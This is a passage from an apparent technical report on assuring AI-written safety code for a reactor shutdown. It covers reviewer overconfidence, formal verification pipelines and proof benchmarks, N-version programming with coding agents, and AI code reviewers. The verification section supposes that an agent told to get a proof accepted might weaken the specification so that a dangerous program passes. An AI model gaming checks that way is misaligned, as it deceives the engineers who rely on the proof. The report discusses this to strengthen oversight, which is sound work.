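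People also misjudge what influences them. Only four of the 37 students in Huang's experiment said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a change, though many more criticized the machine's code. Thirty-five said they had noticed no difference between code by men and code by women, although labeling the author as a woman had the largest effect on their decisions. An approver therefore won't learn much by asking reviewers whether a deadline or an author's reputation affected them.

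### The writer's own confidence

The person who used the model decides that a change is good enough to submit before a colleague sees it. Perry and colleagues (2023) studied this judgement in an experiment with 47 participants. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, participants who had an AI assistant for a set of security-related programming tasks wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that their code was secure.

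That combination is worse than poor code alone, because someone who feels sure of a program has little reason to look at it again or ask for help. The assistants of that period were much weaker than today's, so the study can't show how secure AI-assisted code is now. The experiment by Oh and colleagues, from the same year, can't confirm the result because it used a poisoned model.

Better models would not necessarily remove the problem. Users' trust would be calibrated if their confidence rose in line with the quality of the code, but if it rose faster, they would miss a larger share of the faults, even though there would be fewer of them. Finding out which has happened would require measuring confidence and correctness together, as Perry and colleagues did.

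Recent surveys offer only indirect evidence. The Chinese site IT之家, in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, reports on a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups may be right about their own work. But a beginner who considers the model the better programmer is ill-equipped to catch its mistakes, and should probably not be the final reviewer of a shutdown program.

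### What happens when reviewers have too much to read

An invented example shows how quickly faults can get through. Suppose the plant's engineers review 1,000 changes a year to all its software, 2% of the changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. The number they miss is

```
missed = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)
       = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20
       = 4
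```

The plant then introduces a language model, and the number of changes doubles. The model makes errors at the same rate as people did, so 2% of the changes are still faulty. But the same reviewers have half as much time for each change, and now catch only 60% of the faulty ones.

```
missed = 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.40
       = 16
```

The plant ends up with four times as many undetected faults, though the model is as good as the people it replaced. Doubling the number of changes would alone have raised the total from 4 to 8, and the weaker reviews doubled it again to 16.

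A better model would help less than one might expect. If 1% of its changes were faulty, reviewers would miss 8 faulty ones, twice as many as before. If reviews stayed this weak, the number would return to 4 only if 0.5% of the model's changes were faulty, a quarter of the rate for people. The alternative is to keep the same model and catch 90% of its faulty changes, but reviewers would then have to do better reviews in half the time.

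He and colleagues could not measure the share of faults that reviewers caught, and most companies don't know theirs. A plant could estimate it by adding known faults to copies of real changes and counting how many the reviewers find. It would have to keep those copies out of the software it runs. If the reviewers found 40 out of 50, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. In the first year of the example, the number of missed faults could then be from 2 to 7. The added faults need to resemble real ones, since reviewers who catch every misspelt variable may still miss `read_robust`.

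### Review rules for the shutdown program

Keeping changes small and simple should make them easier to review. Singh and colleagues' result is the best experimental support for this, although they varied complexity rather than size. A single line that changes the timing of the sensor readings can be harder to judge than 50 lines that change the wording of a report.

Splitting a large change into small ones carries its own risk. An agent could submit `read_robust` as a function that nothing uses yet, and the reviewer might approve it as harmless. A second change could then replace `read` with `read_robust` in the main loop, which would look like routine tidying. Somebody therefore has to reread the whole program after the last small change. Rereading ten lines is quick, but the time needed to reread 100,000 is a good reason to keep the safety function separate from everything else.

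**Every change should have an owner who can explain it.** In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 34% of respondents wanted an explicit statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written code, about twice the share who wanted one for human-written code. Far fewer asked for the name of a future maintainer, and that share was nearly the same for both kinds of code. Respondents seem to care more about whether someone understands the change than about whether a maintainer is named.

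*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. About three quarters of these policies required human involvement, and half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. It is not yet clear whether such policies reduce the number of faults.

The reviewer could test ownership of the shutdown program by asking the owner what happens if a cable breaks after the first good reading. The owner should be able to answer without help from the model, and one who can't isn't ready to submit the change. The reviewer can fairly ask the same question about code the owner typed by hand or copied from an older plant ten years ago. Legal responsibility if the reactor fails to shut down is a separate matter.

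The reviewer should work through the critical cases by hand, listing them from the specification before opening the code, because reading a plausible program first tends to shape which cases the reviewer thinks of. For the pressure shutdown, the list would include exactly two high readings, a sensor that fails during operation, a pressure exactly at the limit and a reset during an overpressure. The reviewer then works out what the code does in each case and writes it next to what the specification requires. An approval without the completed list would be invalid, so reviewers could no longer approve code without comment.

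The practitioners who said they rely on this kind of reasoning for AI-written code were describing their habits, so their answers don't show how many faults it catches. The method is close to the comparison of tables at Darlington, except that the analysts there covered every case and not only the ones a reviewer thought to list.

It helps if somebody other than the program's author writes the tests, working from the specification and, if possible, finishing before the code exists. The tests are then less likely to repeat a misunderstanding in the program, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

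These rules should apply to human-written changes too. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the danger of complex code depends on whether it is labeled as human-written or AI-written. A rule for AI-written changes alone would also tempt people to leave the label off. The plant should still keep its record of which parts a model wrote.

Reviewers also need protection from pressure. The finding by Yabesi and colleagues about priority labels is tentative, but it is easy to leave the deadline off the form that the reviewer sees. Limiting the number of changes each person reviews in a day is harder, because a queue will build up whenever the model writes faster than people can read. A queue is still better than hurried reviewing, which raised the number of missed faults from 8 to 16 in the invented plant.

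## Proving that the code meets its specification

In formal verification, engineers write the specification in mathematical notation, and a program checks a proof that the code meets it for every input the specification covers. This includes cases that no reviewer or tester would have thought to check. The comparison of tables at Darlington had the same aim.

As in the Djinnlang experiment, it no longer matters who wrote the code or the proof, at least for the properties the proof covers. The approver has to trust the specification and the checker instead, and both can be small. The specification of the pressure shutdown fits in a few lines. Lean, a language for writing proofs, uses a small core program called the kernel to check each step of a proof against fixed rules.

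### The shutdown rule as a formula

A precondition is a condition the inputs must meet before the code runs, and a postcondition is one the results must meet afterwards. An invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point, such as the start of each pass through a loop. Preconditions and postconditions make up the specification, while loop invariants are usually steps in the proof.

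The shutdown program should have no precondition on its readings, because it has to cope with anything the sensors return. Its postcondition for each 50-millisecond cycle `t` is as follows, where the arrow means "implies" and `shutdown` is false before the first cycle:

```
bad(i, t) = in cycle t, sensor i returned an invalid reading
            or one above LIMIT
count(t)  = the number of sensors i for which bad(i, t) is true

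for every cycle t:
    count(t) >= 2                       =>  shutdown(t)
    shutdown(t-1) and not reset(t)      =>  shutdown(t)
    shutdown(t)  =>  count(t) >= 2 or (shutdown(t-1) and not reset(t))
```

The first line of the rule requires a shutdown in the same cycle as the two bad readings, and the second requires the reactor to stay shut down until someone presses reset. Without the last line, a program that never let the reactor run would meet the specification.

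To prove that the ten-line program obeys this rule, an engineer or a model needs an invariant for the loop over the sensors: after the program has checked `k` sensors, `votes` equals the number of bad ones among them. Before the first sensor, both numbers are zero. If the next sensor is bad, both rise by one, and otherwise neither changes. After four sensors, `votes` therefore equals `count(t)`. The program gives the required result in all four remaining cases, with or without two votes and whether or not somebody has pressed reset.

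The same proof fails for the program with `votes > 2`, because it leaves `shutdown` false when exactly two sensors are bad.

### Where the proof breaks for a dead sensor

The version with `read_robust`, which repeats a dead sensor's last good reading, fails earlier, inside the loop. Suppose the limit is 100 and a sensor dies after a reading of 70:

```
the sensor returned invalid   ->  the number of bad sensors rises by 1
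read_robust returned 70       ->  votes stays the same
```

The invariant no longer holds, and a verifier such as Dafny would report that it could not prove the invariant for this pass through the loop. The proof has to cover every reading a sensor can return, so the verifier finds the error even if nobody thought to test a broken cable.

A failed proof doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. The tool may have run out of time or need another hint, so an engineer has to look at the step that failed. A weaker invariant would not help here, because the tool could then no longer prove the postcondition.

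But either of two small changes to the specification would make the error message disappear and let the dangerous program pass. Somebody could define `bad` by the value that `read_robust` returns instead of the value from the sensor, or add a precondition that every reading is valid. A person under pressure might make either change, and so might an agent instructed to get the proof accepted.

### FORGE: a model and three verifiers in a loop

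Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) joined a language model to formal verification in a pipeline called FORGE. They wanted evidence that could support certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or the car standard ISO 26262. The pipeline has seven steps:

1. Engineers describe the system and write numbered requirements.
2. The model writes Java code in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic. Automatic checks confirm that the code compiles, that each requirement has some matching code and that the code keeps to a restricted style.
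3. A translator turns the Java into a structured model of the program.
4. Another translator extracts a state machine, which lists the controller's operating modes and the ways it can move between them.
5. Further translators produce a formal description for each of three verifiers.
6. Dafny checks preconditions and postconditions. A tool called FDR4 looks for states in which the controller can no longer respond and for endless internal loops. Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks invariants and whether every mode has an available operation. An audit then looks for statements that are true of any program.
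7. If something fails, the pipeline turns the error into an instruction for the model, which edits the Java.

The three test cases came from published designs: a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. They had between 23 and 81 requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the Java code, which ranged from 221 to 618 lines.

| Feedback to the model | Runs | Runs that passed all three verifiers |
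|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Errors from compiling and translating only | 15 | 0 |
| All errors, including the verifiers' | 15 | 15 |

With full feedback, every run took two or three rounds and at most about 15 minutes of checking, excluding the model's writing time. The comparison with the middle row is good evidence that the errors the verifiers reported helped the model pass their checks.

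The study by Wei and colleagues is weaker evidence about dangerous faults. All ten single attempts at the chemical robot failed because the Java didn't compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, only Isabelle flagged that the chemical robot's final mode had no operation available, which Wei and colleagues describe as harmless in the Java program.

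A more serious limit for someone approving a safety function is that FORGE generates the Dafny contracts from the Java, so a wrong threshold in the code would presumably reappear in the contract. If a model wrote `votes > 2`, the controller could still respond in every mode and pass. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check finds missing code but not incorrect code. FORGE's proofs mainly show that a controller is consistent and doesn't get stuck, while the formula for the pressure shutdown comes from what the reactor needs.

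Nobody has proved that FORGE's translators preserve the meaning of the Java, and a team relying on them would have to qualify them as tools. All three cases were controllers of the same general kind, and only Claude wrote code for them. Wei and colleagues present the results as evidence for an engineer to review, and say that certification would still need validated requirements and independent assessment, among other things.

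### How well models write proofs now

Earlier tests suggested that writing the proof was the main obstacle. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the first result on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that need proof annotations, was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) raised this to 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and extra tools. Other languages were harder. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 76% of 157 tasks in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a verifier for Rust.

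Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, then assembled 1,006 problems from programming competitions, each with a specification, Rust code and a Verus proof. GPT-5.5 had the best results among ten models in May 2026. With one attempt per task, it scored as follows:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.2% |
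| Write a proof, given the specification and the code | 13.8% |
| Do all three from a description | 6.8% |

Five months later, the proofs were no longer an obstacle on these problems. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated 1,007 problems from an earlier edition of VeriContest into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each proved every theorem in a sample of ten at every effort setting, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

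Better models account for only part of the improvement. Opus 5.5 could submit each proof up to 40 times and revise it after every error, while GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may also have seen those Verus proofs, which had been public since May. No Lean versions existed before, but the Verus proofs could still have contained useful hints.

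The checks on the agents are worth copying. An agent could write only the proof, and the checker rejected any submission that changed even one character of the code or the theorem, or that relied on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. Anyone with the file can recheck a Lean proof, whereas accepting a Verus result means trusting the automatic solver that produced it.

Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers. They say they don't yet know how far the result carries over to customers' programs, whose specifications somebody has to write from scratch. Experts had already reviewed the benchmark's specifications.

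### The gap between a specification and what people want

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the specification makes. For each of 500 reported problems in real Python projects, they used the known correct fix to build a formal specification. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the problems under different conditions and ran hidden tests on its fixes.

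| What the model had to work with | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem report only | 85.0% |
| The report and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The report and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped a good deal, even allowing for the help it gave by revealing where the fix belonged. A specification the model wrote itself didn't help.

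Only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. The most common defect was that they covered too little of the required behaviour. For example, a specification of the pressure shutdown might include the two-vote rule but omit the requirement to stay shut down until reset. The auditors were also language models, so their verdicts are less certain than a proof.

In this study too, passing the tests was not enough to show that a fix was correct. The success rate for fixes based on the problem report alone fell from 85.0% to 58.2% when auditors searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the correct one.

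If the same model writes the code, the specification and the proof, a fault in the specification can go unnoticed. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a program that should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns zero meets this specification, and Dafny accepts the proof. The equivalent for the pressure shutdown would be proving only that the program calls `stop_reactor` whenever `shutdown` is true. A program that never sets `shutdown` to true would pass.

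Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt another team's pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on a standard set of Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. The model was following the original pipeline's example prompt, which had no postcondition, so the figures are less damning than they look. They still show that Dafny can accept a program without proving much about what it does.

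In one pipeline, every proof had to refer to a specification, but 11% to 15% of the fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faults in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures.

Human authors can make the same mistake. A programmer who misreads "at least two" as "more than two" can put the error into both the code and the formula, then prove that the code satisfies the formula.

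### Is it enough for people to read the specification?

Henniger and colleagues argue that people would almost never need to read the code. Their argument is strong for the pressure shutdown, because the rule is only three lines long and a reactor engineer who has never written a program could learn to read it in an afternoon.

The case for reading the specification instead of the program gets weaker as specifications grow. In VeriContest, the longest specification has 220 lines and the longest program 334, so reading the specification may not save much work. Reviewers also miss mistakes. After experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, Xie and colleagues turned most of the postconditions into small programs, tested them with wrong answers, and found 60 that accepted some. One task was to find two positions in a list, with −1 meaning "not found", and its specification would have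 accepted −9 and −8.

The approver can do the same with the shutdown rule. One test case would have two sensors returning invalid readings while `shutdown` stays false, and the rule must reject it. The approver can also run the verifier on programs known to be wrong. If the `votes > 2` program or the `read_robust` program passes, the specification is too weak or describes the wrong thing. When Ma and colleagues built their specifications, they similarly confirmed that the original faulty code failed to verify.

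A person should therefore approve and lock the specification before anyone tries to prove that the code meets it. A model can still help write the first draft or suggest missing cases.

### What a proof leaves out

Even a complete proof about the ten lines would leave several ways for the shutdown to fail:

| Outside the proof | Example | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the specification omits | A sensor freezes at a normal reading | Review by people who know how the sensors fail |
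| Timing | The right answer arrives after ten seconds | Timing analysis and measurements on the plant's computer |
| The compiler | The installed program differs from the source code | A verified compiler, or a comparison of the two |
| Hardware | A damaged memory cell changes true to false | Separate channels and regular self-tests |
| Sensors | All four sensors read 20 units too low | Calibration and a different kind of sensor |

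The proof also gives no probability of failure on demand. Even if the code is perfect, sensor and hardware failures alone could reach the allowed limit of 1 in 1,000.

Further proofs have closed some of these gaps. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Kästner, Wünsche and colleagues (2018) report that it helped a highly safety-critical application gain certification under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says that MTU Friedrichshafen, a maker of diesel engines for emergency power at nuclear plants, qualified the compiler in 2017.

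CompCert's guarantee holds only for C programs whose behaviour the language defines, so engineers need to check separately for errors such as reading a fifth sensor from a list of four.

The other well-known example is seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart. It could stop a faulty report-printing program from overwriting the shutdown program's memory on a shared computer. People proved that seL4's C code matches its specification. Its developers say the proof also rules out buffer overflows and other common faults. *seL4 and capability kernels*, a set of anonymous notes, puts the work at about 21 person-years and 400,000 lines of proof, though these figures need confirmation from a better source.

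The seL4 proof does not cover everything. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that faults may remain in the handwritten assembly code, the start-up code and the code that manages fast memory, which people review by hand. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel. The proof that programs can't leak information to each other does not cover leaks through timing. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* says that work on covering timing leaks depends on a new agreement about how the hardware behaves.

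The competition problems that cost $1.20 per theorem were short and came with specifications. The seL4 team, which needed 21 person-years, had to write the specification of a whole kernel and prove that thousands of lines worked together, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that proofs are now almost free. Cheaper proofs should still help with the pressure shutdown, which is closer in size to a competition problem. Most of the remaining cost would go into the specification and the evidence in the table.

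### When the proof is good enough

The approver can treat this step as finished when all of the following are true, whoever wrote the code:

- Someone who knows the reactor and did not write the code can explain every line of the specification, including its preconditions.
- The specification rejects a list of known wrong behaviours, and the `votes > 2` and `read_robust` programs both fail to verify.
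- A second person has rerun the proof on a clean computer with the locked specification, and has accepted every assumption it uses.
- The proof is about the exact source code from which the engineers built the installed program.
- Each gap in the table above has its own evidence and a named person responsible for it.

If an engineer changes the code, the old proof may no longer work, and a person or a model will have to repair it. The checker can then test the repaired proof against the same specification, usually within minutes for a program this small. This removes much of the difficulty that led the regulator to ban changes at Darlington, although a change that affects timing or the sensors still requires new evidence about them.

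## Comparing independent versions and independent reviewers

A proof covers one program, whereas an older approach, N-version programming, assumes that any single program may contain faults and runs several at once. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, every program gets the same inputs, and the majority decides the output. If one team writes `votes > 2` and two others write `votes >= 2`, the majority still shuts the reactor down when there are exactly two votes.

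Engineers have long compared independently written programs in real equipment. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. The system disconnected itself if the programs' results differed by more than a set amount. On the railway around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Two programs can't form a majority when they disagree, but detecting the disagreement is enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on.

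The main obstacle was cost, because three versions take about three times as much work as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun experimenting with them. An engineer could now get ten versions of the shutdown program in an afternoon, but they would help only if they failed on different demands.

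### What a vote is worth

Suppose three versions of the shutdown program each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least two fail on the same demand is:

```
two or more fail = 3 × p² × (1 − p) + p³
                 = 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³
                 = about 0.000003
```

That is 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than a single version.

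Now suppose that a tenth of each version's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a sentence in the specification that every team misread. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

```
all three fail from the shared cause     = 0.0001
two or more fail from separate causes    = 3 × 0.0009² = about 0.0000024
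total                                    = about 0.0001
```

The majority is now wrong about once in 10,000 demands, which is ten times better than one version but 34 times worse than the first calculation. Two more versions would reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 100 million if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it would stay at about 1 in 10,000. Shutting down the reactor whenever any one version signalled for it wouldn't help either, because the shared cause would still stop all three from signalling.

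Versions can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each of three versions fails on 10% of the hard demands, independently of the others, and never fails on the rest. Each version still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but at least two fail together about once in 3,600 demands, roughly 90 times as often as the first calculation predicts.

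### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers working independently would make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. To test this, they had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle), and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

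Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They answered questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. An earlier project had used the specification, so they had been able to remove some ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. Every program got a different set of tests, because using the same set might have removed the same fault from all of them.

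They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests. Each test produced 241 results, most of them from intermediate steps, and a program failed the test if any result was wrong or if it crashed.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. Knight and Leveson published the results in 1986 and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

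The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had co-proposed N-version programming, and several of his former students. They said the programmers had worked casually, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of tests on average. The average was 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although those tests may have been chosen for difficulty. A NASA-led group had also produced 20 versions with a more disciplined method and again found that failures were not independent.

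The critics also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults was irrelevant. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the Los Angeles programs for such shared failures.

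Another objection was that a vote goes wrong only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no usable majority has also failed. The objection doesn't apply to the pressure shutdown. That program can only stop the reactor or let it run, so any two versions that are wrong on the same demand give the same wrong answer.

The replies are convincing about independence, but they leave open whether a better process affects shared failures. Knight and Leveson said only a controlled experiment could settle that. They also did not conclude that voting is useless. According to the figures in their reply, groups of three versions failed about 18 times less often than single versions.

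### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran a million random tests and compared the number of shared failures with the number that independence predicts:

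```
none fails       = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − p48)
exactly one      = the sum, over all 48, of the chance that
                   this program fails and the other 47 do not
expected number  = 1,000,000 × (1 − none − exactly one) = 115
observed number  = 429
```

Here `p1` is the share of tests that the first program failed, and so on. The observed number is 29 standard deviations above the expected one, so chance can't explain the difference.

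Most of the shared failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle can be far larger than the second.

Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems still often failed on the same tests. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests. The share of pairs with identical failures was 65% when both programs came from the same agent system and 55% when they came from different ones.

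The table compares the two experiments. The last row is calculated from the average failure rates.

| Result | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million tests, average program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million tests, average group of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | under 2 | under 1 |

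The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but voting improved them by a factor of only three, compared with 18 for the students. Even the factor of three overstates the usual benefit, because much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. Of the groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs, which is a modest improvement for running three programs instead of one.

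The two columns are only roughly comparable because the researchers generated their own tests and wrote their own reference program. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions, including wrong ones.

### Does mixing models help?

Finding out which kind of mixing works best requires more than one problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

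Voting raised the average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. The next table shows how that share depended on what the programs in a group of three had in common.

| What varied | Same for all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
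| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helped most. Changing the prompt hardly mattered, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. The choice of models also mattered. Voting in groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain.

But the best pair of models scored 0.97 for absolute reliability, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Adding a weaker model can introduce more faults than the vote removes, so a plant should compare any group with its best single model before paying for more versions.

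Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest allowed input, where a plant would most need a second version to help. Different failures could also share a cause. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs, and most came from the same mistaken approach.

The models in this study were older or smaller than today's best, and the researchers chose problems of medium difficulty because they needed failures to compare. The percentages may therefore not apply to current models writing ten lines of code for a reactor. Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a favourable case for independence, since the specifications are clear and each problem has one correct behaviour.

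### Two checks that shared a mistake

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a case in which two checks agreed on a badly wrong number. Rovai's software compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted their disagreements about whether an object was still there. One check counted in Python from the original files, and the other queried a database of more than two million statements built from those files. Both returned 932, when the right number was about 220, and the software reported that all its cross-checks agreed.

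Both checks had imported the same list of status codes that meant an object was gone. They treated every code missing from the list as "still in orbit", including codes for docking with another spacecraft. The Gemini 8 capsule, for example, docked with a target vehicle and later landed. One catalogue ended its record at the docking and the other recorded the landing, so the software wrongly counted a contradiction.

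Rovai's first correction, 261, was also wrong because it misread the codes for explosions and collisions. None of the three checks Rovai had built after the first error detected this one.

In 75 trials, Rovai then showed the faulty code to one of three Claude models and asked for another way to compute the count. In some trials Rovai asked for an independent check, and in some also forbade shared code. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932. Rovai included the catalogue's definitions of the codes in 30 of the requests, and 29 of the resulting programs still returned 932. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped when it reached a catalogue code it couldn't classify.

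This result comes from one task and one company's models, none of which could look anything up, so it doesn't establish a general rate. The mechanism is still a concern for plants, because an engineer who shows a model the existing shutdown program and asks for an independent second version may well get the same program with different variable names.

### An ambiguity that defeats every version

Authors who never see each other's code can still end up in Rovai's position, because they share the specification. The specification of the pressure shutdown treats an invalid reading as above the limit but doesn't define "invalid". Suppose a sensor that loses power returns a pressure of zero with no error code. A plant engineer would call that reading invalid, because a running reactor can't have zero pressure. Somebody who knows only the specification could reasonably think "invalid" means that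 the sensor has reported an error.

Three models each write a version in a different language. Versions A and B reject only readings with an error code, while version C also rejects impossible pressures. The limit is 100. Three sensors then lose power, and the fourth reads 120.

| Version | What it treats as invalid | Votes to shut down | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Readings with an error code | 1 | run |
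| B | Readings with an error code | 1 | run |
| C | Readings with an error code or an impossible pressure | 4 | shut down |
| Majority | | | run |

Only version C implements the specification as the engineer meant it, and A and B outvote it. If C had been built on the same assumption as A and B, the decision would have been unanimous and nobody would have seen a warning.

The remedy is to write the definition down. For instance, a reading could count as valid only if it has no error code, lies between 5 and 200, and is less than a second old. Comparing the versions before the plant runs them, and asking why C disagrees with the others, would be a good way to discover that the definition is missing.

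### AI systems as reviewers

A second reviewer may miss the same faults as the first, just as a second version may contain the same faults. This matters because many teams now use AI systems to review code.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) on 90 changes that agents had proposed to Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the project's usual tests, but the researchers ultimately labelled 55 of them wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

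The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. These rates depended on the model and the effort, and more effort helped.

The published counts also show how much a second reviewer would add. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28.

```
accepted by both, if independent = 26 × 28 / 55 = about 13
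accepted by both, observed       = 21
```

Requiring approval from both would let 21 wrong changes through instead of 26. Independent reviewers would have let through about half as many as Opus alone. Asking the same reviewer twice could help even less. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, it reached the same verdict every time.

The reviewers were probably better than their acceptance rates suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model judged that the original problem report did not require what the failing test checked. Only six changes clearly broke a requirement in the report, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of them. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer had described the defect. For the shutdown program, a defect described in a review should block approval until a person has dealt with it. Two of the three researchers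 work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review, although the results do not favor such tools.

People and AI systems may complement each other better than two AI systems do. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, October 2026) took 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then had ten models look for bugs in the old code. The best result covered only 20.8% of the bugs the maintainers had fixed, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of them.

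A panel of models judged that 84% of the unmatched findings were real bugs, and a person who graded a sample mostly agreed. The agents tended to find different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed.

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| No code for a kind of input the program should handle | 18.0% | 7.7% |

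An agent might therefore be a good choice for finding the wrong comparison `votes > 2`, but a worse one for noticing that the program has no rule for frozen sensors.

The agents also tended to find the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna several times. For a typical kind of bug, its runs overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Other models found a maintainer-fixed bug 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5% of the time when none had.

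The comparison suggests that a second model will mostly confirm what the first one found, and that people who know how the software behaves in use will add more. It doesn't show whether human or AI reviewers are better at finding bugs, because maintainers often fix what users report and may never have looked for the bugs that the agents found.

### Getting real diversity, and measuring it

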